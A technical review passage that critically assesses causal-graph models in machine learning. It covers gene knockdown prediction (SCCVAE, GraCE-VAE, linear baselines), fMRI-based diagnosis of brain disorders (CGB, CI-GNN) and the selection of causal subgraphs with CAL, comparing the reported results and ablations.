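Knockdowns can show which way an arrow in the causal graph points. If genes A and B rise and fall together in control cells, either could be the cause. If knocking down A lowers B, but knocking down B leaves A unchanged, then A affects B. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect is direct, because A might act on B through a third gene.

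The task is to train a model on some gene knockdowns and predict gene expression after others. A causal graph might help because a new knockdown should affect other genes through the same causal links as the knockdowns in the training data.

### SCCVAE: a causal layer inside an autoencoder

Liu, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Learning genetic perturbation effects with variational causal inference*, built this idea into a model called SCCVAE. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few random variables and then generates data from them. It isn't a GNN, but one of its layers passes effects along arrows. It makes a prediction in four steps:

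1. An encoder compresses a control cell's expression of 8,563 genes into 512 numbers, Z. Each number belongs to a "module", which is meant to represent a group of genes.
2. A second encoder turns the identity of the knocked-down gene into a shift S, which gives the direct effect on each module. The model describes each gene by how its expression varies across control cells, so it can also describe genes whose knockdown it has never seen.
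3. The causal layer calculates the final state of the modules, U, from U = AU + Z + S, where A is the adjacency matrix.
4. A decoder turns U into the predicted expression of all the genes.

Solving the equation in the third step gives

U = (I − A)⁻¹(Z + S)

Suppose there are three modules, with an arrow of weight 0.5 from the first to the second and one of weight 2 from the second to the third. If every entry of Z is 1, the modules have the values 1, 1.5 and 4. A knockdown that shifts the first module by −1 changes them to 0, 1 and 3. Without the arrow from the second to the third, the third module would be 1 with or without the knockdown.

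The researchers impose a graph by masking A, much as CASTLE+ masks its input weights. In the main version, the mask only fixes the order of the modules and allows arrows in one direction along it. This rules out loops without the acyclicity penalty that NOTEARS uses. The mask still allows 130,816 arrows, and the model learns their weights in training, so the "learned graph" is a dense table of weights rather than a short list of causes.

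The mask also constrains the network less than it seems to. A shift can act on all 512 modules directly, so a knockdown can affect a module that no arrow reaches. And if the decoder starts by multiplying its input by a learned matrix, as is usual, that matrix could replace (I − A)⁻¹. Models with different arrows could then make identical predictions, so accurate predictions are weak evidence for any particular arrow.

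### Four versions of the graph

Liu and colleagues tested SCCVAE on 279 knockdowns that clearly changed K562 cells. They divided the knockdowns into five groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the other four. They compared the learned graph with a graph that GSP, a causal discovery algorithm, had inferred from control cells, with a random graph, and with a version they describe as having no mask. In that last version, however, the decoder receives Z plus the shift directly, so there are no arrows between modules.

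The table shows the mean and standard deviation of each measure across the unseen knockdowns. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and energy distance measure how far the predicted population of cells is from the real one. Correlation compares the predicted and actual changes in expression. The last measure is the share of genes that changed in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Learned graph | GSP graph | Random graph | No mask |
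|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All genes** | | | | |
| Squared error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 5.42 ± 2.95 | 5.69 ± 3.67 | 7.79 ± 2.70 | 5.80 ± 3.99 |
| MMD (lower is better) | 0.229 ± 0.019 | 0.231 ± 0.027 | 0.268 ± 0.026 | 0.232 ± 0.029 |
| Energy distance × 100 (lower is better) | 2.99 ± 0.96 | 3.00 ± 1.04 | 3.32 ± 0.70 | 2.99 ± 1.12 |
| Correlation (higher is better) | 0.498 ± 0.164 | 0.461 ± 0.200 | 0.538 ± 0.119 | 0.435 ± 0.206 |
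| Right direction (higher is better) | 0.630 ± 0.051 | 0.622 ± 0.063 | 0.644 ± 0.052 | 0.618 ± 0.066 |
| **50 most variable genes** | | | | |
| Squared error × 1,000 | 6.51 ± 5.37 | 6.89 ± 6.41 | 10.1 ± 5.42 | 7.28 ± 6.85 |
| MMD | 0.236 ± 0.032 | 0.240 ± 0.041 | 0.289 ± 0.041 | 0.243 ± 0.044 |
| Energy distance × 100 | 3.38 ± 1.60 | 3.28 ± 1.67 | 3.89 ± 1.30 | 3.29 ± 1.82 |
| Correlation | 0.500 ± 0.205 | 0.474 ± 0.238 | 0.519 ± 0.178 | 0.413 ± 0.258 |
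| Right direction | 0.612 ± 0.082 | 0.616 ± 0.091 | 0.633 ± 0.072 | 0.610 ± 0.094 |

Liu and colleagues focus on MMD. For all genes, the learned graph beats the version with no mask by 0.003 and the GSP graph beats it by 0.001, while the standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.03. All four versions predicted the same knockdowns, so a small gain could still be consistent across them, but only comparing the versions on each knockdown would show that. Predicting that nothing changes gives an MMD of 0.240. SCCVAE improves on this by 0.011, and the version without arrows improves on it by 0.008.

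The learned graph's lead over no mask was larger on correlation, at about a third of a standard deviation. But the random graph scored higher than the learned graph on both correlation and the direction of change.

The random graph was clearly worst on squared error and MMD. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that SCCVAE depends on learning real regulatory relationships. But the weights of the permitted arrows are trainable, so training could have set the random ones to zero and matched the version with no mask. The random graph's MMD was worse than that of predicting no change, which suggests that training went wrong, in addition to true arrows being missing. Liu and colleagues suspect that the strengths of the shifts became extreme.

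How they choose those strengths also helps the model somewhat. CRISPR turns some genes down further than others, so for each unseen knockdown they multiply S by the number that best fits the average expression measured after that same knockdown. They argue that a single number can't make up for a model that has learned nothing about regulation. That is reasonable, but the number sets the size of the predicted change, which directly affects the squared error.

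Liu and colleagues also tried to interpret U and found that knockdowns of genes with related functions, such as those encoding parts of the proteasome, lie close together. This grouping is plausible, but SCCVAE starts with similar descriptions for genes that vary together, so the causal layer may contribute little to it.

### GraCE-VAE: a known network and a hidden causal graph

*Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (Zhang, Li and Zheleva, 2025) describes GraCE-VAE, a model that uses two separate graphs. The first is a known biological network of 5,000 genes and 2,694 pathways, whose 31,690 edges represent physical interactions between proteins, membership of pathways and links between pathways. A GNN encoder passes messages along these edges, but the decoder does not use the biological network. The second is a causal graph of 105 hidden variables, learned during training. Each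 perturbation shifts one hidden variable, and the effects travel along the causal graph's arrows.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model on cells with a single gene perturbed. They tested it on new cells with the same perturbations and on cells with two genes perturbed at once, which it had never seen. In the table, R² measures how well predicted expression matches actual expression in genes that respond to the perturbation, where 1 is perfect. The standard deviations are across ten training runs.

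| Model | R², single genes | R², unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GraCE-VAE | 0.945 ± 0.011 | 0.785 ± 0.024 |
| Half the biological edges replaced with random ones | 0.927 ± 0.013 | 0.779 ± 0.021 |
| No biological network (CMVAE) | 0.902 ± 0.021 | 0.738 ± 0.021 |
| No causal graph (VGAE) | 0.949 ± 0.012 | 0.717 ± 0.064 |

Replacing half the edges with random ones lowered R² for single genes by 0.018, about one and a half standard deviations. A drop this large over ten runs is unlikely to be chance, so the real edges seem to help the encoder. For unseen gene pairs, R² fell by 0.005, well within the variation between runs. Even with half its edges random, GraCE-VAE kept 58% of its advantage over CMVAE for single genes and 88% for pairs.

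The remaining real edges may have preserved most of the benefit, and a completely random network would test this. Random replacement can also change how many neighbours each gene has. Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026), in *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, warn that explanations from biological graphs may emphasise hubs and heavily studied genes instead of a disease mechanism. A shuffle that kept each gene's number of neighbours, like the one used for tropical cyclones, would show whether the specific edges matter.

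The experiment with random edges doesn't test the learned causal graph, because it replaced only biological edges, which aren't claims about causes. The comparison with VGAE, which has the same kind of encoder but an ordinary decoder, does test it. VGAE did equally well on single genes but clearly worse on unseen pairs, which is fairly good evidence that the causal decoder helps with new combinations. The benefit might come from the arrows, or from having each perturbation act on one hidden variable, which makes two perturbations easy to combine. Testing a version with the same hidden variables but no arrows would distinguish between these explanations.

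Zhang and colleagues match the hidden variables to processes such as the cell cycle and interferon signalling, but they describe the matches as qualitative support and do not claim to have recovered the true graph.

### How simple baselines compare

The simplest way to predict the effect of perturbing two genes is to add up their separate effects, a baseline that Zhang and colleagues don't include. If a gene's expression is 5 in control cells, 7 after the first perturbation and 4 after the second, the additive prediction for both is 7 + 4 − 5 = 6. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested this baseline on data from the same screen. It had substantially lower error than all seven deep learning models, including GEARS, which draws on known similarities in gene function. The baseline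 used no data on gene pairs, whereas the deep learning models had trained on 62 pairs.

For unseen single genes, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Y contains the average expression of each gene after each perturbation. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, P does the same for each perturbed gene, and W determines how the two combine. The vector b is each gene's average across the training perturbations. If a gene wasn't perturbed in training, the model uses its row in G to predict the effect of perturbing it. None of the deep models consistently beat this model, or even b alone. Only a linear model that took P from a separate perturbation dataset consistently beat the others.

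The study covers four datasets and average expression only. None of its seven models was built around a learned causal graph, but Liu and colleagues compared SCCVAE with the same kind of linear model:

| Model, unseen knockdowns, all genes | Squared error × 1,000 | Correlation | Right direction | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.17 | −0.002 | 0.496 | 0.240 |
| GEARS | 7.34 | 0.160 | 0.551 | 0.239 |
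| scGPT (a Transformer) | 10.1 | 0.535 | 0.717 | 0.266 |
| Linear | 4.38 | 0.496 | 0.627 | Not applicable |
| SCCVAE | 5.42 | 0.498 | 0.630 | 0.229 |

The linear model predicted average expression about as well as SCCVAE, without any information about the strength of the unseen knockdowns. Unlike the linear model, SCCVAE also predicts how individual cells vary.

An inferred gene network can also be used directly to predict the effects of a perturbation. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2024) includes a baseline that infers a network and passes the effects along it linearly. GEARS did better than this baseline, but it didn't consistently beat a simple average in the later tests.

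Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found a simple baseline that beat the leading deep models. *Systema* (2025) found that simple averages performed about as well as GEARS, scGPT and a third model across ten datasets. Many perturbations change cells in similar ways, so an average can score well without capturing anything specific to the perturbed gene.

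The evidence in 2026 is more mixed. In *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, Stańczak and Niazi (2026) cite TxPert, a model based on a graph of known biological relationships, which beat the additive baseline. They also describe a benchmark of 27 methods in which the rankings depended on the kind of generalisation tested. They found no study that isolates the value of known biochemical equations by comparing models that use them with models that use rewired equations and with equally large models that have none. Whether learned causal graphs help is a broader question, but answering it requires the same controls.

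Lorch, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a clearer success in *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling*. In their model, each gene's level drifts according to the levels of the others until the cell reaches a steady state. The model had a lower MMD than each rival, including the additive baseline, on roughly 80% or more of the unseen pairs, except that PEPER, which adds a learned correction to the additive prediction, did about equally well on one of the two datasets.

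### Checking the arrows against knockdowns

The arrows need to be tested separately from the predictions. This is difficult for SCCVAE and GraCE-VAE, whose arrows connect hidden variables that nobody can knock down individually, but easier for models whose arrows connect genes.

In CausalBench, Chevalley and colleagues use gene knockdowns to test learned causal graphs. For an arrow from A to B, they compare B's expression in cells where A has been knocked down with its expression in control cells. A large difference supports the arrow. They also estimate how many real effects the graph omits. By these measures, methods that learned from knockdowns did no better than methods that used only control cells, although access to interventions had helped in simulations. Causal methods also did no better than non-causal ones. Chevalley and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to methods that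 can't handle so many genes.

Chevalley and colleagues (2025) report in *The CausalBench Challenge* that contest entries later improved significantly on these results. One of the top performers, Mean Difference, simply scores the arrow from gene A to gene B by how much B's average expression changes when A is knocked down.

*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) compared this method with five others. On clean simulated data with ten genes, two causal methods recovered the true graph better than Mean Difference, scoring 0.92 and 0.90 against 0.80 on a version of F1 that gives more weight to avoiding false arrows. With 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, Mean Difference did best.

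It also scored highest on real data from melanoma cells, where many other methods scored close to random. When Sprengel and Velten used all 221 perturbed genes, no two methods' graphs shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows, so at most one of the graphs can be close to the truth.

However, the test on real data favours Mean Difference. If A affects B and B affects C, knocking down A changes C, so a false direct arrow from A to C passes the test. Mean Difference draws an arrow wherever such a change appears. Sprengel and Velten acknowledge that their measures can fail to distinguish direct from indirect effects.

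In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang replaced real knockdowns with the predictions of four deep models and ran four causal discovery algorithms on them. They conclude that the models exaggerate the effects of perturbations and make it harder to recover the gene network.

Lorch and colleagues try to separate direct from indirect effects. They use their trained model to calculate each perturbation's initial push on every gene and the change in expression once the cell settles. They then find the matrix of direct effects that best links the two:

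A = −VL⁺

The columns of V are the initial pushes, the columns of L are the final changes, and L⁺ is the inverse of L, or the nearest equivalent if L has no inverse. Suppose gene 1 acts on gene 2 with strength 0.5, gene 2 acts on gene 3 with strength 2, and each gene returns to its normal level at rate 1. A push of 2 on gene 1 leaves genes 1, 2 and 3 above normal by 2, 1 and 2 respectively. Gene 1 affects gene 3 only through gene 2, so when the calculation also includes similar pushes on the other genes, the entry in A for a direct effect of gene 1 on gene 3 is zero.

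They applied this method to 1,000 genes in K562 cells and checked the 50 strongest arrows. For 66% of these, knocking down the first gene significantly changed the second, compared with about 14% for all pairs. But the model had trained on those knockdowns, so this partly measures how well it fits its training data.

In a harder test, the model was retrained several times, each time without the knockdowns of about a fifth of the 41 genes where these arrows start. For the 25 strongest arrows from withheld genes, knocking down the first gene significantly changed the second 2.7 times as often as the base rate. The reported ratios imply that 18 of the 25 arrows matched a significant change and that the base rate for these genes was about 27%, so their knockdowns change more genes than most knockdowns do. The 66% in the first test is about 2.5 times that base rate, not the 4.8 times that Lorch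 and colleagues report.

The harder test supports the learned arrows, because they predicted the results of knockdowns left out of training. It doesn't show whether arrows based on correlations in control cells would have done as well. It also doesn't confirm that the effects are direct, which would require perturbing the first gene while holding the genes in between fixed.

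## Diagnosing brain disorders from causal brain networks

Researchers who train a network to diagnose autism or depression from a causal brain graph mostly judge the graph by whether it agrees with earlier clinical studies. They can rarely check an arrow in the graph by switching off a region of a person's brain, the way geneticists can check one by knocking down a gene.

### From a scan to a graph

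Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which change when nearby neurons become more active. Researchers use an atlas to divide the brain into about 90 to 360 regions and average the signal within each one. The regions become the nodes of a graph, and the edges are usually correlations between the regions' signals. A GNN then classifies the whole graph as belonging to a patient or a healthy person.

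Passing messages along these correlations may not help. In *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis*, Han, Su and colleagues (2025) found that logistic regression and other simple models matched or beat most of the GNNs they tested on four large fMRI datasets. Four standard GNNs also became less accurate as the graphs included more edges. Han and colleagues point out that each node usually starts with its correlations with every other region, so the nodes already hold much the same information, and averaging over neighbours makes them even more alike. A causal graph could therefore beat a correlation graph just by mixing less information between nodes.

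### CGB: replacing correlations with transfer entropy

Febrinanto, Simango and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Causal Graph Structure Learning via Curvature for Brain Disease Classification*, describe CGB, which builds a directed graph for each person from transfer entropy, a measure that Causal Local States can use to rank possible neighbours. For regions J and I, it is

T(J→I) = H(next I | past of I) − H(next I | past of I and J)

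where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a region's activity is either high or low, and its own past leaves the next state a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If adding J's past allows a correct guess 90% of the time, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits and the transfer entropy is 0.53. CGB draws an arrow if the value exceeds a threshold, which is 0.1 for most of the datasets. In this example, a correct guess about 68% of the time would be enough.

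The calculation considers only two regions at a time, so a third region that drives J first and I later can produce a false arrow from J to I, even though the scan includes that third region.

CGB then rewires the graph to remove bottlenecks, which are edges that carry all the information between two parts of the graph. It finds them using curvature, which for an edge between i and j is

2/dᵢ + 2/dⱼ − 2 + 2t/max(dᵢ, dⱼ) + t/min(dᵢ, dⱼ) + a term for loops of four nodes

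where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of neighbours and t is the number of triangles that include the edge. If i and j each have three neighbours and there are no triangles or loops of four, the curvature is −0.67. Linking one of i's other neighbours to j creates a triangle and raises the curvature to 0. CGB multiplies each possible improvement by the transfer entropy of the new arrow and favours high scores when it draws an arrow at random. It can also delete an arrow where curvature is high and transfer entropy is low.

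Febrinanto and colleagues say this rewiring preserves the causal information, but it adds arrows that the discovery step rejected because their transfer entropy was below the threshold.

### How well CGB classifies

The four datasets cover schizophrenia (COBRE, 72 patients and 75 controls), attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder with marijuana use (ACPI, 62 and 64), autism (ABIDE, 402 and 464) and Alzheimer's disease (ADNI, 54 and 211). The table shows F1 scores for diagnoses instead of arrows.

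| Model | COBRE | ACPI | ABIDE | ADNI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainNetCNN (no graph) | 0.692 | 0.583 | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| BrainGB (correlation graph) | 0.600 | 0.455 | 0.629 | 0.514 | 0.549 |
| BrainNETTF (learned graph) | 0.522 | 0.640 | 0.698 | 0.488 | 0.587 |
| Bargrain (mixed graphs) | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.717 | 0.522 | 0.680 |
| CGB | 0.759 | 0.762 | 0.745 | 0.588 | 0.713 |

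CGB scored highest on all four datasets, but the differences were very few people. The reported rates imply that the COBRE test set had 29 people, and that CGB and Bargrain each classified 22 of them correctly. On ABIDE, CGB classified 125 of 175 people correctly and BrainNetCNN classified 121. On ADNI, CGB identified 10 of 11 patients but also misclassified 13 of 42 healthy people as patients. Febrinanto and colleagues used a single split into training and test data, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary with another split.

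In one ablation, they replaced the causal graph with a thresholded correlation graph, and F1 fell. This version also lacked the rewiring, so the drop reflects both changes. Comparing it with their other ablation, which kept the causal graph but left out the rewiring, would better isolate the effect of the causal graph. They plot both results without giving the numbers, and compare each only with the full model. They didn't test a random graph.

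*BrainDyn* (2026) compares graphs more directly, though the task is forecasting brain activity rather than diagnosis. In most settings, a Granger-causality graph did worse than both a correlation graph and a graph that linked nearby locations.

CGB's graph also doesn't limit what the classifier can use. Each region starts with its transfer entropy values for all the other regions, and the final layers receive every region's representation. The classifier can therefore use the transfer entropy between two regions even if the graph has no arrow between them.

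To interpret the graph, Febrinanto and colleagues show the strongest arrow in one person's brain network, from the left juxtapositional lobule cortex to the right inferior frontal gyrus. They plot the two regions' signals and point out moments when the second follows the first. But this arrow was calculated before the classifier saw the data, so it can't show what the classifier relied on. They also compare heatmaps of patients and controls, find the differences subtle and inconsistent, and credit the GNN's "black-box" ability to find complex patterns.

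### Inferring direction from slow scans

Transfer entropy depends on which signal changes first, and fMRI is poorly suited to showing this. According to the review *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2017), scanners usually record less than one image per second, and blood oxygen peaks three to six seconds after neurons fire. Suppose region A drives region B within a tenth of a second, but the blood response takes five seconds in A and four in B. B's signal will then peak first, and the arrow in the causal graph may wrongly point from B to A.

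Slow sampling also obscures the delay between cause and effect. According to *Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder by Causal Influence Strength Learned from Resting-State fMRI Data* (2019), slow sampling weakens the influences that appear with a lag and strengthens those that appear within a single image. CGB's measure uses only the lagged influences.

Researchers have proposed several ways round this:

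- **Faster scans.** Newer scanners can record up to ten images per second, but with much more noise. The 2017 review cites simulations by Seth and colleagues which suggest that sampling faster than this might overcome the problem. The title of their 2013 paper, which *RnR* (2025) cites in its work on slowly sampled data, gives the main finding: Granger analysis of fMRI withstands the blood response but not slow sampling.
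- **Using the noise.** The 2019 autism study infers direction from the shape of the data. Under certain assumptions, the leftover noise is independent of the supposed cause only if the arrow points the right way.
- **Using same-time links.** *Whole-brain causal discovery using fMRI* presents CaLLTiF, which tests for dependence both within an image and between successive images. It was much more accurate than the alternatives on simulated scans based on the wiring of the macaque brain.

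On human scans, CaLLTiF found mostly same-time effects, which suggests that a method based only on lags misses much. Its graphs were also very consistent from person to person, which is encouraging, but a shared bias in the blood response would also produce consistent graphs.

*Fast Scalable and Accurate Discovery of DAGs Using the Best Order Score Search and Grow-Shrink Trees* (2023) reports that in earlier simulations of large brain networks, discovery methods usually missed many real links, though most of the links they found were real. These results ignore the direction of the links.

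### CI-GNN: a "causal" part of the correlation graph

Zheng, Yu and Chen (2023), in *CI-GNN*, keep the correlation graph and train a network to pick out the connections that are "causally related" to the diagnosis. Their graphs have 116 regions and 1,334 edges, a fifth of all possible pairs. The network works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns each region into 64 numbers, from which a decoder tries to rebuild the original graph. The first 56 numbers are called α and are meant to be causal. The other eight, β, are meant to capture everything else.
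2. A training term rewards α for containing information about the diagnosis Y that β lacks, and penalises overlap between α and β.
3. A second decoder builds a new graph from α alone. The more closely two regions' α values align, the closer the edge between them is to 1.
4. An ordinary GNN classifies the new graph.

The training term in the second step is

I(α; β) − I(α; Y | β)

and training tries to make it small. The first part is the information that α and β share. The second is the conditional mutual information, H(Y | β) − H(Y | α, β). If β leaves 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis and adding α reduces this to 0.4, the conditional mutual information is 0.5.

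Zheng and colleagues justify this term by analogy with Granger causality, since it measures how much α improves a prediction when β is already known. But Granger causality also relies on time order, which is absent here. Conditional mutual information has the same value whether α causes Y or Y causes α. If depression or patients' drugs weaken a connection, the term rewards that connection just as much as one that contributes to depression. It would also reward traces of a particular scanner if the hospital using it supplied more patients than controls. The new graph is also undirected, because the alignment of two regions is the same in both directions.

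The separation of α from β is also weak. In a test on synthetic graphs, a measure of dependence between them fell from 0.044 to 0.032 over 100 rounds of training, compared with 0.043 without the penalty. If the GNN in the last step receives the usual node features, it still has access to every region's correlations, including those the new graph leaves out. Zheng and colleagues' formula for the prediction includes the original node features, but they don't specify what these are for the brain data.

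### Accuracy of CI-GNN

Zheng and colleagues tested CI-GNN on autism (ABIDE, 528 patients), depression (REST-meta-MDD, 828 patients) and schizophrenia (SRPBS, 92 patients), with similar numbers of controls. These figures come from their appendix; the main text lists 848 patients for depression, which is inconsistent with the total it reports. The table shows the mean accuracy and standard deviation over three runs.

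| Model | Autism | Depression | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (nonlinear, no graph) | 0.69 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.02 |
| GCN | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.08 |
| GAT | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.11 |
| GIN | 0.67 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 0.82 ± 0.08 |
| CI-GNN | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.03 |

CI-GNN did better than the support vector machine, which did better than all three ordinary GNNs. The schizophrenia test sets had only about 18 people, so CI-GNN classified about one more person correctly per run than the support vector machine did. Its lead on depression is more substantial but depends on the design of the last step. With either of the other two GNN types, or another way of pooling the regions, accuracy was 0.66. Zheng and colleagues chose the best design for each dataset, apparently using the same scores they report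 as results.

The comparison with other explanation methods also seems to contain a copying error, because four of the methods have identical accuracies, F1 scores and standard deviations for autism and depression.

A separate test held out each of 17 hospitals or research sites in turn. CI-GNN had a mean accuracy of 0.71 on autism and 0.73 on depression, compared with 0.64 and 0.69 for SIB, which selects a subgraph without a causal term. CI-GNN beat SIB at 13 of the 17 sites in each dataset. It was less accurate at the larger autism sites, so weighting sites by number of people lowers its mean accuracy on autism to about 0.69. This is good evidence that the predictions carry over to new sites, but the test didn't measure whether the same connections stood out at each one.

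### Agreement with clinical studies

CI-GNN highlighted these connections:

| Disorder | Highlighted connections | Support that Zheng and colleagues cite |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Those of the left rectus, and from the left amygdala to two frontal areas | One study found the left rectus most useful for predicting response to treatment; another found abnormalities in the amygdala connections |
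| Autism | Within the somatomotor network, and between the superior temporal and parahippocampal gyri | Earlier studies of both |
| Schizophrenia | Between the left hippocampus and the left parahippocampal area | A study of genetic risk |

This is evidence of plausibility, and some of it is weaker than it looks. The left rectus result came from another graph network and concerned response to treatment, not diagnosis. Judging by its title, the study cited for the link between the temporal and parahippocampal gyri was about unaffected parents of people with autism.

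Zheng and colleagues also treat surprising results inconsistently. When three rival explanation methods highlighted dense connections in the cerebellum of people with depression, they called this "incompatible with our common sense", because the cerebellum controls movement, and concluded that these methods had picked up spurious correlations. Neuroscientists have also linked the cerebellum to emotion and thought. But when CI-GNN highlighted unreported connections between the cerebellum and the visual network in autism, Zheng and colleagues described this as a possible "novel discovery".

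Some agreement between an explanation and earlier studies would arise by chance. If earlier studies have linked 5% of all connections to depression, an explanation that highlights 60 connections at random will match three on average and has a 95% chance of matching at least one. Agreement can also come from a shared bias. If patients move their heads more than controls during scans, both the earlier studies and the new explanation may pick out the connections that movement distorts. And like the flood network with the faulty sensor, the classifier may rely on something else, such as which scanner was used.

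Mesinovic and colleagues are more favourable to CI-GNN. They think its sparser cerebellar connections suggest that the other methods found spurious ones. But they write that CI-GNN does not deliver formal causal inference, and rank it in the lower two of their three tiers of evidence. The top tier requires replication in at least two independent groups of patients, experiments or prospective studies, and an analysis of how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result.

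The only direct test of CI-GNN's explanations used synthetic graphs, in which a house-shaped or ring-shaped pattern determines the label. CI-GNN scored 0.88 at finding the pattern, while four other methods scored between 0.82 and 0.86.

### Stronger tests of the explanation

A stronger test is whether an explanation stays the same after a change that doesn't affect accuracy. Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, trained two classifiers on the same 871 ABIDE scans. They differed only in how they measured the distance between two people's correlation matrices, and had almost equal areas under the ROC curve (0.709 and 0.718). The researchers then suppressed each region in turn and ranked the regions by how much each classifier's score changed. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.66. These classifiers weren't GNNs, but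 the result shows that good accuracy on these data doesn't establish which regions matter.

*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) warns that tiny changes in connectivity often shift the highlighted subgraph drastically without changing the diagnosis, and recommends reporting a range of explanations with confidence intervals. Zheng and colleagues compared two people with autism to the group average and found strong somatomotor connections in all three, though in different patterns. They didn't report whether retraining gave the same connections.

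*XAI-Refine* (2026) sets out a stricter procedure for models that predict a person's age from a brain scan. It trains a model five times and takes the 1% of connections with the highest average importance. A connection counts as a finding only if at least four of the five runs agree on whether strengthening it raises or lowers the predicted age. Random signs would pass this test 37.5% of the time, so the procedure also checks whether the same connection and direction turn up again, and whether changing the connection moves the prediction as claimed.

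Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Febrinanto and colleagues report deleting the highlighted connections to see whether the diagnosis changes. This test would be easy to run, and comparing its effect with that of deleting equally strong connections elsewhere would show whether the highlighted ones matter more to the network.

Researchers have to stimulate one end of a brain connection to find out whether it carries influence. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity based on spontaneous circuit dynamics* does this in monkeys and predicts the effects from activity recorded without stimulation. The review *Artificial intelligence as a surrogate brain* describes how a trained brain model could help choose where to stimulate people. It also describes virtual surgery on such models, which is easier than stimulating a real brain but only shows how the model responds.

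Neither CGB nor CI-GNN has been tested with brain stimulation. If stimulating one region changed another as CGB's arrows predict, that would support the arrows. CI-GNN is instead meant to find connections that cause the disorder, so testing it would require changing a connection and seeing whether the patient's symptoms change.

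## Selecting the causal part of an input graph

CI-GNN looks for the part of each person's brain graph that determines the diagnosis, rather than learning a causal graph among variables. Most papers on "causal GNNs" take this approach. Their data consist of graphs, such as molecules, and each graph has a label, such as whether the molecule causes mutations. The researchers assume that one part of the graph, such as a nitro group (NO₂), determines the label, and they train the network to find it.

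The result contains no causal arrows, since a bond between two atoms doesn't mean that one causes the other. The only causal claim is that some part of the graph determines the label. The researchers assume this before training, and the network learns only which part it is.

In these methods, one component selects part of the input graph and another predicts the label from it, so the selected part also serves as the explanation. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) calls such methods self-explainable. Researchers have tested these explanations more directly than those of the networks in earlier sections, because they can plant a known cause in artificial graphs and check whether the network selects it.

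### How CAL splits a graph

Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, describe a method called CAL, which is meant to stop a GNN from relying on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. If most of the mutagenic molecules in the training data contain carbon rings, for example, a network may learn to look for rings. (Papers in this area usually call a shortcut a "confounder", even when it isn't a common cause of anything.)

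CAL works in four steps:

1. A GNN computes a representation for each atom. Two small networks use these to give every atom and bond a causal score between 0 and 1. A bond with a causal score of 0.9 has a "trivial" score of 0.1.
2. CAL makes two copies of the molecule, one weighted by the causal scores and the other by the trivial scores. Each copy passes through its own GNN layers, which turn it into a single vector.
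3. One classifier has to predict the label from the causal vector. Another has to give every label the same probability when it receives the trivial vector.
4. CAL adds the causal vector of one molecule to the trivial vector of another, chosen at random. A third classifier has to predict the first molecule's label from the sum.

The last step imitates an intervention. It follows the backdoor adjustment, a formula from causal inference for the effect of setting C to a particular value:

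P(Y | do(C)) = Σₛ P(Y | C, s) P(s)

Here C is the causal part, s is a possible remainder of the graph, and Y is the prediction. Suppose molecules with an NO₂ group have a 90% chance of being classed as mutagenic if they also have rings, and a 70% chance if they don't. Suppose also that 90% of molecules with NO₂ have rings, but only half of all molecules do. The average for molecules with NO₂ is then 88%, but the formula gives 80% because it weights the two cases by how common rings are among all molecules. CAL mixes vectors instead of molecules because swapping atoms could produce chemically invalid molecules.

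Random mixing makes the trivial part useless for predicting the label, but it doesn't ensure that the shortcut ends up in the trivial part. If CAL gives the rings a high causal score, they stay with the NO₂ group in every combination and remain as useful as before. The second classifier doesn't prevent this either, because it can meet its training objective by ignoring its input and always giving equal probabilities. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether CAL finds the cause.

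### Where CAL improves accuracy

Sui and colleagues tested CAL on 8,000 artificial graphs, each with one of four shapes attached to a larger base graph. The task is to name the shape. In the biased training data, 90% of the "house" shapes are attached to trees, compared with 10% of the other shapes, so a network can use the tree as a shortcut. The test data have no such bias. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three standard GNNs.

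| Network | Unbiased training data | The same, with CAL | Biased training data | The same, with CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90.94 | 95.12 | 86.00 | 93.31 |
| GIN | 96.74 | 96.94 | 89.62 | 95.25 |
| GAT | 92.69 | 96.66 | 87.62 | 92.56 |

The GIN results are the best evidence that CAL counters shortcuts, since CAL added 5.6 points on biased data and only 0.2 on unbiased data. For GAT, CAL added 4.9 points with the bias and 4.0 without it, so most of that gain probably doesn't come from countering shortcuts.

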